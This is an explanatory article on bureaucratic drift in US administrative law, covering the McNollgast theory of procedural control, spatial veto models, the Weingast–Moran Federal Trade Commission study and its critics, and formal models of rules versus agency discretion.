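# Bureaucratic drift and the use of procedures to control it

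## Why legislatures delegate and what can go wrong

Bureaucratic drift occurs when the agency that carries out a law moves policy away from what the lawmakers agreed when they passed it. Most of the writing on the subject concerns the United States, where Congress passes statutes, the president signs them, and officials in hundreds of agencies work out what the statutes require in practice. If a statute calls for safer cars, for example, an unelected official usually decides whether manufacturers must fit seat belts or airbags, and by what date. The legislators and the president whose agreement produced the statute are called the *enacting coalition*. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) asked whether and how elected politicians can make sure that officials carry out their intentions. The three have also published together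 as "McNollgast".

### Why legislators hand decisions over

Legislators sometimes write the details of policy themselves, but they usually lack the knowledge. Setting a limit on a pollutant takes chemistry, medicine and some idea of what a factory can afford, and a legislator who votes on banking one day and fisheries the next has little chance to learn any of it. Even a well-informed legislature would lack the time, because agencies together make far more decisions than Congress could debate. Conditions also change after a statute passes, and an agency can respond to new information faster than two chambers and a president can agree on an amendment.

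Legislators may also delegate to avoid blame. The political scientist Morris Fiorina pointed out in the 1970s that detailed regulation is sure to antagonise some constituents, so a legislator who wants re-election may do better to "let the agency take the blame and the Congressmen the credit". *The Political Economy of Law*, a 2005 survey by McNollgast, accepts this point and adds that Congress may delegate very controversial matters so that voters hold the president responsible for the result.

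Economists call the party that hands over a task the *principal* and the party that carries it out the *agent*. The agent has its own interests and information. Clients and lawyers have this relationship, as do shareholders and managers. In bureaucratic drift, the enacting coalition is the principal and the government agency is the agent. The principal must spend resources to employ and supervise the agent, and it is worse off whenever the agent chooses something other than what the principal would have chosen. Delegation makes sense as long as the gains in expertise and time outweigh these losses and expenses combined.

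*Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011), a legal scholar's survey of the field, identifies two conditions that together make delegation a problem: divergent preferences and unequal information. If an agency knew much more than Congress but wanted exactly the same things, its knowledge would only help. If the agency had its own aims but Congress knew everything the agency knew, Congress could spot any departure at once, though its members might not agree on a law to reverse it. When both conditions hold, the agency can pursue its own aims and Congress may not notice.

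Agency officials may know better than legislators whether a problem calls for regulation at all, which instrument would work (price controls or tradable pollution permits, for example), or how much effort the job takes. This advantage is easy to exaggerate. As McNollgast observes, Congress has its own staff, its own budget and audit offices, and many constituents and interest groups eager to inform it. But finding and checking the facts takes time and effort, so legislators will sensibly leave some misconduct undiscovered because the search would take more than it was worth.

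### Choosing the wrong agent, and not seeing what the agent does

Unequal information causes problems at two points. The first is before the appointment, when the principal may pick the wrong agent because it cannot see what the candidates are really like. Economists call this *adverse selection*. Suppose the president nominates someone to head an agency that supervises banks, and the Senate must confirm her. At her hearing she promises vigorous enforcement. She may mean it, or she may hope for a well-paid job at a bank in four years and intend to offend nobody before then. Both kinds of nominee have reason to give the same answers, so the senators learn little from asking.

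*Moral hazard* arises after the appointment, when the principal cannot observe everything the agent does. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models an agency that answers to an overseer such as a court. The agency first decides whether to regulate. If it does, it chooses how much work to put into things the court can see, such as a thick record and a reply to every objection, and how much to put into things the court cannot judge well, such as the soundness of the underlying science. Both kinds of work improve the regulation, and both are a burden on the agency. The court looks at the visible work and can then only uphold the regulation or strike it down.

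In the model, court review can raise the overall quality of regulation, but it also distorts the agency's effort. The agency does too much of the work the court can see and too little of the work it can't, because only the visible work helps get the regulation past the court. This happens even though the agency and the court both prefer better regulation to worse.

### Slack and drift

An agent can fail its principal through slack or drift. *Slack* is too little effort or care, as when a factory inspector signs the forms without making the visits. *Drift* is effort toward a different goal, as when an inspector makes every visit but applies a stricter or more lenient standard than the coalition agreed. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson distinguish the two but note that some authors, including McCubbins, Noll and Weingast in 1987, use "drift" for both, while others call slack "shirking".

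The distinction between slack and drift matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, when slack is the main problem, society gains from an overseer who is more hostile to regulation than society is, because such an overseer forces the agency to work harder, provided the demands are not so severe that the agency gives up regulating. When drift is the main problem, the same overseer helps only by deterring regulation altogether, and society could do at least as well by either abolishing the oversight or banning the regulation. These results come from a simple model with one agency and one overseer who can only say yes or no, but they are still a good reason to treat slack and drift as separate problems.

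Drift has several causes. The industry that an agency regulates may win it over, which is known as capture. Officials may be thinking about their next job. They may also share the outlook of their profession, so that engineers focus on engineering problems and economists on prices.

Drift must also be measured from a fixed point. The theory uses the bargain that the enacting coalition struck, which may differ from what the public wanted or what the present Congress wants. (When later politicians pull policy away from the original bargain, the term is *coalitional drift*.) But in *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits* (1994), the law professor Michael Asimow raised the possibility that a coalition never agreed on the point at issue and hid its disagreement behind a vague instruction to the agency. An official who chooses one reading of such an instruction has not obviously departed from any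 bargain.

### How an American agency makes a rule

Congress creates most federal agencies by statute. The statute gives the agency a task and the powers to perform it, often including the power to make rules that bind the public much as a statute does. The president nominates the agency's leaders and the Senate confirms them, but permanent civil servants, whom a new president cannot simply dismiss, do most of the work. The statute leaves the agency *discretion*, which is the range of decisions it may lawfully choose among.

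The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs how agencies use that discretion. *The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley 2019) describes it as an attempt to calm lawyers and businesses alarmed by the New Deal and the wartime expansion of government. An ordinary rule requires few steps. The agency publishes a notice of its proposal and accepts written comments from anyone interested. After considering them, it publishes the final rule, with a concise statement of its basis and purpose, in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The rule can take effect no sooner than thirty days later. When an agency decides an individual case by formal adjudication, it must follow trial-like procedures.

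Anyone harmed by a rule can usually challenge it in court. Judges consider whether the agency had the legal power to make the rule, whether it followed the required steps, and whether its reasoning was "arbitrary and capricious", the Act's phrase for a decision made without adequate reasons. If they find a fault, they can strike the rule down or send it back to the agency. They do not write a replacement, and they only occasionally order an agency to act when it has done nothing.

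The Act's text imposes few requirements, but from the late 1960s judges read further duties into it. An agency must now disclose the evidence it relies on, answer every significant comment, and start again if the final rule strays too far from the proposal. Congress and successive presidents added other requirements, including a White House review of the costs and benefits of major rules. Bagley compares the result to sediment, because no single layer is especially objectionable but together the layers can dam the stream.

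### Control before and after the agency acts

Politicians who worry about drift can act after the agency does (*ex post control*) or before (*ex ante control*). After the agency acts, Congress can hold hostile hearings, cut its budget, attach a clause to a spending bill that forbids the agency to enforce a particular rule, or pass a new statute that overturns the decision. Beforehand, a coalition can write the statute in such detail that the agency has little discretion. It can also impose *procedural controls*, which are rules on how the agency must decide, such as what evidence it needs, who bears the burden of proof, whether it must hold a hearing, and what a court may review. Or it can use *structural controls*, which determine who decides, where the agency sits in the government, how it recruits its staff, and who can veto its decisions.

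Ex ante and ex post controls overlap, because officials who expect punishment after the fact will avoid provoking it. Weingast called the powers that Congress holds in reserve "the big club behind the door", and these powers can work without being used. For the same reason, a year with no hearings and no budget cuts proves very little, since Congress may have lost control of its agencies or may have such firm control that it need not act. The weakness of ex post control is that somebody has to discover that an agency has drifted, and then enough legislators have to agree to do something about it. Ex ante controls appeal to a coalition because they keep working when its members are busy with other things.

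### What procedures are for

Lawyers traditionally explained administrative procedure without reference to this contest. Magat and Schroeder noted in *Administrative Process Reform in a Discretionary Age* (1984), three years before McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's first paper on the subject, that people commonly judged procedural reforms by their fairness, accuracy and efficiency. In the rationale Asimow sets out, notice and comment produces better rules because outsiders supply facts that officials lack. It costs relatively little because it skips slow steps such as cross-examination. People also accept the outcome more readily once they have been heard, and the chance to comment partly makes up for the agency head being unelected.

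McCubbins, Noll and Weingast proposed a political explanation in 1987. They argued that much administrative law exists "for the purpose of helping elected politicians retain control of policymaking" (quoted in *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, from Wikisum's archive of graduate students' reading notes). Procedures oblige an agency to gather politically useful information and make it public, which strengthens the threat of punishment. They also shift part of the burden of enforcement from politicians to constituents and courts. And they make it harder for an agency to pursue policies that the groups with procedural rights oppose, so a coalition can favour its friends in later decisions by choosing who gets those rights. The sequel, *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), treated an agency's structure and procedures as an agreement between the legislators and the president, in which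 each gives up some freedom to push the agency its own way later.

The two explanations can both be true of the same rule. McNollgast grants that notice and comment protects the rights of individuals, and argues only that this cannot fully explain the procedure, since an agency could collect the information it needs by much simpler means. Asimow accepts that Congress has sometimes designed special procedures to help particular groups, but he doubts that it did so in the APA, because he knows of no trace of such a purpose in the Act's legislative history. That is a fair objection to a claim about what legislators intended in 1946, but a weaker one to a claim about what procedures do. The political view has the better case on effects because, as Bagley argues, stricter court review of new regulations helps those who stand to lose from government action, whatever anyone intended.

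The theory does not depend on a low opinion of officials, although an early and influential line of work assumed that they try to maximise their budgets, power or leisure. Gersen finds the evidence mixed and reports a general consensus that nobody knows what the typical official wants. Agencies do not appear to expand their authority systematically, and some have refused more. The Environmental Protection Agency insisted before the Supreme Court, in a case decided in 2007, that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases. The Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco before reversing its position.

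In Asimow's reading, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast assume only that officials follow their own idea of the public interest, which may differ from the one in the original bargain. Such officials may regulate more zealously than the coalition wanted or decline to regulate at all, and they may be entirely sincere.

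## Why correcting an agency afterwards rarely restores the original policy

When an agency departs from the bargain behind a statute, Congress can respond by passing another statute. In their 1989 sequel, McCubbins and colleagues argued that this usually fails to restore the original policy, even if Congress sees exactly what the agency did and no politician has changed their mind. The agency's action replaces the *status quo*, the policy that stays in force if nobody passes a law. Legislators compare every new bill with the status quo, so changing it leads to different deals.

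### A bargain on a single line

Suppose pollution policy runs along a line, with higher numbers for stricter rules. The House wants 2, the Senate wants 5 and the president wants 8. Each prefers policies closer to its own number, and each can block a new law. They enact a law that sets the policy at 5.

Suppose the agency then implements 7. The House and the Senate would both like to return to 5, but the president vetoes the bill because 7 is only 1 unit from his preferred policy and 5 is 3 units from it. The same problem arises at every point from 2 to 8, because any move down hurts the president and any move up hurts the House. The agency can therefore choose any policy in that range without fear of a new statute.

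If the agency implements 10 instead, all three want a lower policy. The president's ideal is 8, which is 2 units from 10, so he accepts anything between 6 and 10. The House and the Senate would go lower, but he would veto anything below 6. All three prefer 8 to anything higher, so the new law falls between 6 and 8, and they can't restore the original 5. Where it falls in that range depends on bargaining. It can be close to 6 if the two chambers convince the president that they won't make another offer after a veto, or close to 8 if he convinces them that they would come back with a better one.

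| Policy the agency implements | House accepts | Senate accepts | President accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 13 | No new law |
| 7 | −3 to 7 | 3 to 7 | 7 to 9 | No new law |
| 10 | −6 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 6 to 10 | New law between 6 and 8 |
| 12 | −8 to 12 | −2 to 12 | 4 to 12 | New law between 4 and 8 |

The bottom row also suggests how the original bargain could have come about. If policy stood at 12 before the statute, the three could have agreed on anything between 4 and 8, and they settled on 5. An agency that kept the old policy despite the statute would give them the same range of options again, and they might well strike the same deal. Most other departures from the statute would give them a different range.

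The president has more options than this example allows. McCubbins and colleagues point out that he can dismiss the heads of many agencies and issue executive orders without anyone's approval. If the agency moves to 3, the House will block a corrective statute, but the president can still replace the agency's head. Congress has no equally quick remedy if the agency moves to 7. McCubbins and colleagues therefore expect Congress to care more than the president does about fixing an agency's structure and procedures in advance.

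### How an agency can break up a coalition

The article's other example leaves out the president and has a single chamber with three members. Policy now has two dimensions: how strict the pollution rules are, and how far they favour existing factories over new ones. Member C is a one-person committee with the sole right to propose bills. Members 1 and 2 can only vote yes or no, and two votes pass a bill.

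McCubbins and colleagues present this as a diagram without numbers, so the distances here are invented to make the steps easier to follow. The three members' ideal policies are at the corners of a triangle, each 10 units from the other two. The existing policy is 8 units from member 1's ideal and 6 units from member 2's.

C wants a law as close as possible to C's ideal and needs one more vote. Member 1 will support any policy less than 8 units from their own ideal, so C can offer one only about 2 units from C's. Member 2 likes the status quo more and would insist on a policy 4 units from C's ideal. C therefore makes the deal with member 1, and the bill passes by two votes to one. The law is now about 9.2 units from the ideal of member 2, who voted against it.

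The agency then implements a different policy, which is 5 units from member 1 and 7 units from member 2. Everybody notices immediately. C proposes a return to the law as enacted and loses, because members 1 and 2 both prefer the agency's version. C must now find the best deal available against the new status quo. This time member 2 is less satisfied than member 1 and easier to win over, so C and member 2 pass a law that is 7 units from member 2 and 3 units from C.

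The new law is 3 units from C, compared with 2 for the original law, and about 8.9 units from member 1, compared with 8. Member 1 is worse off despite having voted to keep the agency's version, and only member 2 has gained. This happened even though monitoring was perfect and nobody's preferences changed.

A slightly different diagram would show different losers, and no member can know in advance which way an agency will stray. If legislators dislike this uncertainty, all of them, including those outside the winning coalition, have a reason to prevent departures rather than correct them afterwards. McCubbins and colleagues add that each politician will otherwise spend effort lobbying the agency for his or her preferred policy, which is wasteful for the group. An agency that can choose which politician to please can also demand something in return. Judges can likewise upset a bargain by reinterpreting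 a statute, as McCubbins and colleagues believe happened with the Clean Air Act.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The result that the original coalition can never restore its agreement assumes that the agency acts, the legislature responds once, and the game ends. McCubbins and colleagues concede in a footnote that more complicated things can happen when the relationship is repeated. With the invented numbers, for example, member 1 would vote to restore the old law if he looked one step ahead and saw C's deal with member 2 coming, since an outcome 8 units away is better for him than one 8.9 units away. Legislators who expect to work together for years can also promise to defend each other's bargains, and an agency head who needs a budget every year has to consider what angry legislators might do next time.

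The other assumptions matter less, but each could distort the result. One is that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. A real agency can't be sure that the president will protect it at 7, so it may stay closer to 5 to be safe. Another is that each chamber acts as a single person. A third is that the committee's bill comes to a vote without amendments. The paper acknowledges that this is uncommon in the House and almost unknown in the Senate, but argues that open amendment produces similar results.

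The line example also leaves out that two thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, note that the person who matters is the president or the legislator whose vote completes the two thirds, whichever is closer to the middle. If that legislator wanted 6, the agency would be safe only between 2 and 6, and at 7 it would face a new law. Overrides shrink the range in which an agency can move freely, but they don't remove it.

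Legislators may also want the agency to have this freedom. Callander and Krehbiel study a legislature that needs a supermajority to act, where events can change a law's effects after it passes. (They call this change "drift", which is different from bureaucratic drift.) Suppose three legislators want outcomes of 2, 5 and 8, and each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual outcome and the one they want. They set the policy at 5, and then events move the outcome to either 3 or 7, with equal probability. At 3 the first legislator blocks any correction, and at 7 the third does. Each of these two has an expected loss of 13. An agency that also wants 5, and is free to adjust its rules, would keep the outcome at 5 and cut their loss to 9, so both should agree to leave the agency alone. But this requires an agency that wants something near the middle. The legislator at 2 would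 never agree to an agency that wanted 7, because it would impose a loss of 25 on them.

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast say that their model describes a problem politicians have to solve, and that they solve it by constraining agencies beforehand. They don't claim that agencies constantly depart from the original policy without being corrected. Their argument is hard to test by counting uncorrected departures, because successful prevention would leave few to count.

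### The Federal Trade Commission

The spatial argument concerns new statutes, but legislators can also threaten an agency's budget or its leaders' careers. Weingast himself had earlier made a well-known case that such threats work. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control*, Weingast and Moran (1983) tested whether agencies act independently of Congress or are controlled by it, using the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law.

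The FTC looked like a bad example for anyone who believed that Congress controls agencies. In the 1970s it tried to restrict advertising to children, brought antitrust cases against the largest oil and cereal companies, and investigated used-car dealers, undertakers and opticians. By 1979 it had a reputation as a runaway agency. Senators held hostile hearings that September, and over the next two years Congress halted the rule on children's advertising and the most controversial investigations.

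In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, a 1982 magazine account of the research, Weingast and Moran argued that the FTC had been doing what its overseers wanted and that those overseers had then changed. Most of the criticised projects had begun in Congress or at its urging, and as late as 1977 Congress was complaining that the FTC moved too slowly. Michael Pertschuk, who became FTC chairman that year, had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, whose consumer subcommittee oversaw the agency. After the 1976 election the subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six, and only two of the six had served on it before.

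Weingast and Moran measured the senators' preferences by the scores that Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal pressure group, gives legislators for their votes. These scores alone correctly predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average score fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38.

They then compared the subcommittee's scores with the mix of cases the FTC brought from 1964 to 1976. If Congress was in control, a more liberal subcommittee should have meant a larger share of cases under new consumer laws and a smaller share under the older laws the FTC had usually enforced. They found this pattern. The share of cases under the Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to disclose the cost of credit, rose with the scores of both the subcommittee and its chairman. The share under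 older laws, such as the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses from price discrimination, fell as the scores rose.

In Weingast and Moran's account, Congress rarely needs to hold hearings because it has other ways to influence agencies. Appropriations subcommittees reward agencies that serve their members' constituents, committee members influence appointments long before the confirmation hearing, and their staff keep in touch with agencies informally. Weingast and Moran concluded that the weakness was in the committee system, since a subcommittee that controls an agency may want quite different things from Congress as a whole.

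### What the critics disputed

Critics disputed the study's measure of what senators wanted and its explanation for the changing caseload. In a letter published in Regulation's *Politics and Economic Inefficiency*, Paul Chassy of Catholic University pointed out that Wendell Ford, the subcommittee's new chairman, had a low ADA score but a good record on consumer protection. Chassy attributed the drop in Robinson-Patman cases to the departure of a chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, and the drop in consumer cases to a decision to write general rules instead of suing companies one at a time.

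The FTC did turn to rules. According to Muris's *Rules Without Reason*, it began sixteen major rulemakings within fifteen months of a 1975 Act that confirmed its authority to write them, and three more by the end of 1978. But Weingast and Moran's estimates stop in 1976, so these rulemakings could have distorted only the last part of their series. The change of chairman is a more serious problem, because the president chooses the chairman and a new one can alter the caseload regardless of what the subcommittee wants.

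The political scientist Terry Moe pressed this point in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a summary from the same archive of students' notes, he described the old FTC as a source of jobs for politicians' friends. After the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's group published a damaging report, President Nixon appointed two successive chairmen who cleared out the staff and made the agency active. Congress mostly went along, though some members resisted because they would lose this source of jobs. *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission* also credits the new leadership with the aggressive agenda, but lists encouragement from Congress as one thing that helped. Moe was probably right that a study of one Senate subcommittee would credit Congress with some of the president's work, but this doesn't show that Congress had no influence.

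Moe also doubted that Congress's tools for correcting agencies work well. Cutting the budget of an agency that enforces a law too weakly will only weaken enforcement further. New legislation is hard to pass, so agencies have little reason to fear it. Presidents make the appointments, and Congress usually accepts them. More generally, he argued that the theory shows how control could work and then assumes that it does.

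Robert Katzmann of the Brookings Institution, writing in the same letters column as Chassy, noted that the study left out the House almost entirely. The turnover on the subcommittee also coincided with better business lobbying and a loss of public faith in regulation. Weingast and Moran replied that Katzmann's explanation, based on the professional habits of the FTC's lawyers and economists, could not account for year-to-year changes in the mix of cases. They argued that such habits limit what an agency can do, much as union contracts limit the design of a factory without being the reason anyone builds it.

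That is a reasonable answer to Katzmann's point about professional habits, but it doesn't deal with the other trends. Consumer protection was gaining support in Congress, in the FTC and among the public during the thirteen years the estimates cover. One reading a year of one subcommittee's opinions can't easily separate its influence from everything else moving in the same direction. Muris (1986), in *Regulatory Policymaking at the Federal Trade Commission*, challenged the claimed extent of congressional control, and Weingast and Moran (1986) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Congress and Regulatory Agency Choice*. The anonymous notes in Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran* mention serious problems with the original statistics and a reworked analysis by Weingast, Moran and Randall Calvert. The archive's owner does not vouch for the notes, but there is enough independent criticism to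 treat the estimates as suggestive at best.

### Why a quiet Congress is hard to interpret

An absence of hearings does not reveal who is in charge, as Weingast's image of the club behind the door implies. On the line used earlier, with the bargain at 5, four different situations could all involve a Congress that holds no hearings and passes no laws. The agency may want 7 but stay at 5 because it fears punishment. It may want 5 itself, in which case nobody is controlling it or needs to. It may have moved to 7 without anyone checking, which is abdication. Or Congress may know that the agency is at 7 but be unable to act because the president would veto the bill.

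Telling obedience from agreement takes evidence about what officials want, such as their earlier careers, internal memos, or proposals that staff drafted and leaders dropped. Pertschuk, for example, may well have shared his old committee's views. Complaints and failed bills would help identify a stalemate, since legislators who are satisfied or not paying attention have no reason to propose a reversal. Congress may not have been especially quiet about the FTC anyway. In *Federal Trade Commission policy making and Congress, 1970-1983*, Mitchell (1984) found Congress's oversight thorough and reviewed many attempts to influence the agency.

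The most useful evidence comes from cases where one overseer changes and everything else stays the same. The spatial model predicts that if the Senate moves from 5 to 4, an agency at 7 is as safe as before, because the president still protects it. If a new president wants 6, the agency loses that protection at once. A theory in which a Senate subcommittee dominates would predict that the agency also responds to the Senate's move.

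The years from 1977 to 1979 came close to such a test, because the subcommittee turned away from consumer activism while Pertschuk remained chairman of the FTC. If fear of punishment controlled the FTC, the agency should have changed course before the 1979 hearings. It did not, and Congress had to use its sanctions. Weingast and Moran blamed the many proceedings already under way and perhaps an unusually stubborn or short-sighted chairman. Both explanations are plausible, but either way the threat of sanctions failed to deter the agency when it and its overseers most clearly disagreed.

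The punishment stopped the FTC, but it served the senators of 1979, who wanted less consumer regulation than the sponsors of the 1975 Act had. Even if an agency responds promptly to its current overseers, the coalition that wrote the law may lose what it bargained for.

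## Writing detailed rules or leaving discretion

A coalition that can't rely on later punishment to protect its policy has to settle as much as it can in the statute. McCubbins and colleagues argued in their 1989 article that if the coalition's members can state the outcome they want, their best control is a specific statute, which tells the agency what to achieve and how. If the right policy depends on technical knowledge the members lack, or on facts that keep changing, they can't write it down in advance, so they fall back on procedures that favour the groups they meant to serve.

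Congress sometimes writes detailed rules and sometimes leaves discretion to agencies. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating Powers*, note that it voted in 1973 to raise Social Security benefits by 11 percent and in 1974 to raise the minimum wage to $2.30 in three steps, which left officials nothing of substance to decide. But the Clean Air Act of 1970 required industries to use the "best available control technology" and let the Environmental Protection Agency work out what was best.

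A specific statute can also be enforced despite the president's veto, which protected the agency at 7 in the earlier example. If the statute clearly sets the policy at 5, someone harmed by a move to 7 can sue, and a court can strike down the move without a vote in Congress. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, give the example of benzene, a toxic solvent. If Congress had written a limit of one part per million into the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Secretary of Labor would have had little choice but to apply it.

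Legislators who know too little to supervise an agency, however, may also know too little to write detailed rules themselves. The Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930 was very precise, but Congress largely left the affected industries to work out the figures, according to the legal scholars Farber and Frickey, whom Epstein and O'Halloran quote.

### What a fixed rule costs

Political scientists use many versions of a simple model of this choice. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the coalition's best policy depends on the state of the world, such as how poisonous a chemical is. The state can be any number from −1 to 1, all equally likely, and the best policy is the same number as the state. The agency observes the state before it acts, but the coalition has to write the law without knowing it. The agency is also biased and always prefers a policy 0.5 higher than the coalition's best policy.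 The coalition's loss is the square of the distance between the actual policy and its best policy.

The best fixed rule is 0, the middle of the range. Its loss is 0 when the state is 0 and 1 at either end of the range, and the average loss is 0.333. With free discretion, the agency always sets the policy 0.5 too high, so the loss is always 0.25. The coalition therefore does better by giving the agency discretion, even though it knows the agency is biased.

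The legislature does better still by setting a ceiling. Suppose the law allows any policy up to 0.5. When the state is below 0, the agency overshoots by 0.5 as before. When the state is above 0, the agency has to stop at 0.5, which is never further from the best policy than the agency's preferred choice. The average loss falls to 0.167.

Laws often contain limits of this kind. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let the president cut tariffs by up to 50 percent. Epstein and O'Halloran also describe a law that keeps farm price supports between 60 and 90 percent of "parity", a benchmark price. Limits on both sides are useful when the coalition can't tell which way the agency is biased. If the law in the example sets a floor of −0.5 as well as a ceiling of 0.5, the average loss is 0.167 whether the agency's bias is 0.5 upwards or downwards.

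The best arrangement depends on the size of the bias:

| Agency's bias | Average loss with a fixed rule at 0 | Average loss with free discretion | Best ceiling | Average loss with that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0 | None needed | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 0.7 | 0.333 | 0.49 | 0.3 | 0.261 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 |

Free discretion is worse for the coalition than the fixed rule once the bias passes about 0.58, so at 0.7 the coalition would prefer the rule if those were its only choices. The best ceiling is better than the fixed rule until the bias reaches 1, where the ceiling is 0, the agency always chooses 0, and the two arrangements are the same.

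The range of possible states also matters. If the state ranges from −2 to 2, the average loss is 1.333 under the fixed rule but still only 0.25 under discretion for an agency with a bias of 0.5. If the state ranges only from −0.5 to 0.5, the average loss under the fixed rule is 0.083, which is better than under free discretion. Gersen reports that formal models often have the same result: the less politicians know about a policy's effects compared with officials, the more discretion they will want to give.

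A fixed rule produces a loss even when it is followed perfectly, because it does not adjust to the state. An unbiased enforcer who applies the rule at 0 every time produces an average loss of 0.333, as would an AI system that could not depart from the rule. The same enforcer would produce no loss if it were free to respond to the state. Removing discretion to prevent drift therefore replaces the loss from the agency's bias with the loss from a fixed rule, and whether the coalition gains depends on how biased the agency was and how much circumstances vary.

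A statute can avoid some of this loss by containing a formula instead of a number. Epstein and O'Halloran describe a view of delegation in which Congress decides what should happen in each circumstance and the president only determines which circumstance has arisen. The Supreme Court adopted this view in a 1998 case. In the model, a law that set the policy equal to the state would be perfect. But the coalition would have to know the formula, and someone other than the agency would have to be able to check the facts. Otherwise an agency with a bias of 0.5 could report a state 0.5 higher than the real one.

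### Choosing an agent who shares the aim

The free-discretion column of the table illustrates the *ally principle*. A principal should prefer an agent who shares its aims, and should give an agent more discretion the closer their aims are. Airline safety is a good candidate for delegation on this view. Epstein and O'Halloran point out that Congress and the president both want fewer accidents at a reasonable cost to the airlines, and that legislators get little credit when planes land safely.

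When no ally is available, legislators can try to create one. By the late 1980s many members of Congress wanted to close some surplus military bases, but nobody wanted to vote for a list that included a base at home. The Democratic majority also feared that a Republican Defense Department would choose bases in Democratic districts. In 1988 Congress gave the job to an independent commission and allowed no more than half of its staff to have worked for the department. The defense secretary and Congress could accept or reject the commission's list but not amend it. The commission recommended closing 86 bases, and the House overwhelmingly defeated a motion to block the list.

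Congress still put one fixed rule into the law, requiring the savings from each closure to exceed the costs within six years. A Virginia congressman had asked for this rule. Fort Monroe, the army base in his district, contained so much old refuse, including unexploded Civil War shells, that the savings from closing it would not have covered the cleanup for at least 25 years, and the base stayed open. The rule looked like ordinary financial prudence, but it protected some of the bases in the worst condition.

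The ally principle has exceptions, one of which concerns expertise. In the model above, the agency gains expertise without effort, but real officials have to work to acquire it. Gersen describes a 2004 model by Bendor and Meirowitz in which an official who disagrees with the politicians may be more willing to do this work, so politicians may sometimes prefer to delegate to someone other than their closest ally.

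Another exception concerns businesses that have to guess how an agency will treat them. In *Rule versus Discretion* (Montagnes and Wolton 2017), a firm decides whether to pay to enter a new market before anyone knows how much harm its product will cause. Regulation reduces both the harm and the firm's output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the legislature's ideal level of regulation is 6 if the harm is severe and −2 if it is mild. Regulation can't go below 0, so an agent who shares the legislature's aims would choose 6 or 0, an average of 3. A fixed rule could be set at 2, the average of the two ideals. The firm may therefore enter under the rule but stay out under discretion, even though the agent and the legislature want the same thing.

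In this situation, Montagnes and Wolton find that the legislature can usually do better than the fixed rule by appointing an agent who is biased towards business. Such an agent will regulate lightly enough for the firm to invest but will still respond to the facts. But once the firm has invested, the legislature will want to replace the agent with a stricter one. If the firm expects this, the appointment won't reassure it, and the legislature may have to settle for the fixed rule.

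The political scientist Kathleen Bawn wrote in 1995 that legislators face technical uncertainty about what a policy will do and procedural uncertainty about what the agency will choose. Making an agency more independent can improve its expertise, but it also makes the agency's aims harder to predict. Suppose the loss to the coalition is the square of the distance between the outcome and the coalition's target, and each error is equally likely to be in either direction. A tightly controlled agency aims at the target but misjudges the policy's effect by 0.6, so the loss is 0.36. A fully independent agency judges the effect perfectly but aims 0.5 too high or too low, so the loss is 0.25. A partly independent agency might make unrelated errors of 0.3 in judgment and 0.3 in aim. Its average loss is 0.18, the sum of the two squares, so the coalition would prefer it to either extreme.

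These figures are invented, but they show why the best amount of independence depends on both kinds of uncertainty. If the technical question is easy, the coalition loses little by keeping control.

### Discretion in American statutes

Epstein and O'Halloran tested whether Congress behaves as these models predict. They took 257 important laws from 1947 to 1992, most of them from a list by the political scientist David Mayhew. For each law they counted the major provisions in a published summary and calculated the share that gave the executive branch authority to decide something. They then checked for fourteen kinds of constraint, such as an expiry date, a spending limit, a duty to consult, or a right of appeal. The discretion score is

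*d* = *r* × (1 − *k*/14)

where *r* is the share of provisions that delegate and *k* is the number of kinds of constraint in the law. If half of a law's provisions delegate and it contains seven of the fourteen constraints, it scores 0.25.

The average score was 0.18. Only nine laws scored above 0.5, and twenty-five gave the executive no discretion. Some of the twenty-five were simple, like the law that created a holiday for Martin Luther King's birthday, but others set taxes, Social Security benefits and the minimum wage. These are among the most contentious subjects in American politics, so avoiding blame can't be the only reason that Congress delegates. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that Congress writes tax law in detail because legislators gain a great deal from giving particular companies and industries special breaks, and would lose this opportunity if an agency wrote the tax code.

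They then compared laws passed under unified government, when one party holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress, with laws passed under divided government. Congress should expect more drift when the president, who appoints the agencies' leaders, belongs to the other party. The discretion score was 0.04 lower under divided government, after adjusting for the complexity of the subject and how unrepresentative the committee was. This is a moderate effect, about a fifth of the average score. The estimate was about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

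Laws on complex subjects left agencies more discretion, as the theory predicts. Epstein and O'Halloran measured complexity mainly by the number of committee hearings. This measure is rough, since a committee may also hold hearings because a subject is popular with voters. But they got similar results when they measured complexity by the breadth of the committee's responsibilities.

Congress also delegated more when the committee that handled the bill had unusual views. Congress has to choose between two imperfect ways of filling in a law's details, relying on the committee or leaving them to the agency, much as a company can make a part or buy it from a supplier. A chamber that distrusts its own agriculture committee may prefer to leave the details to the agriculture department, even though the committee's views don't make the department any more trustworthy.

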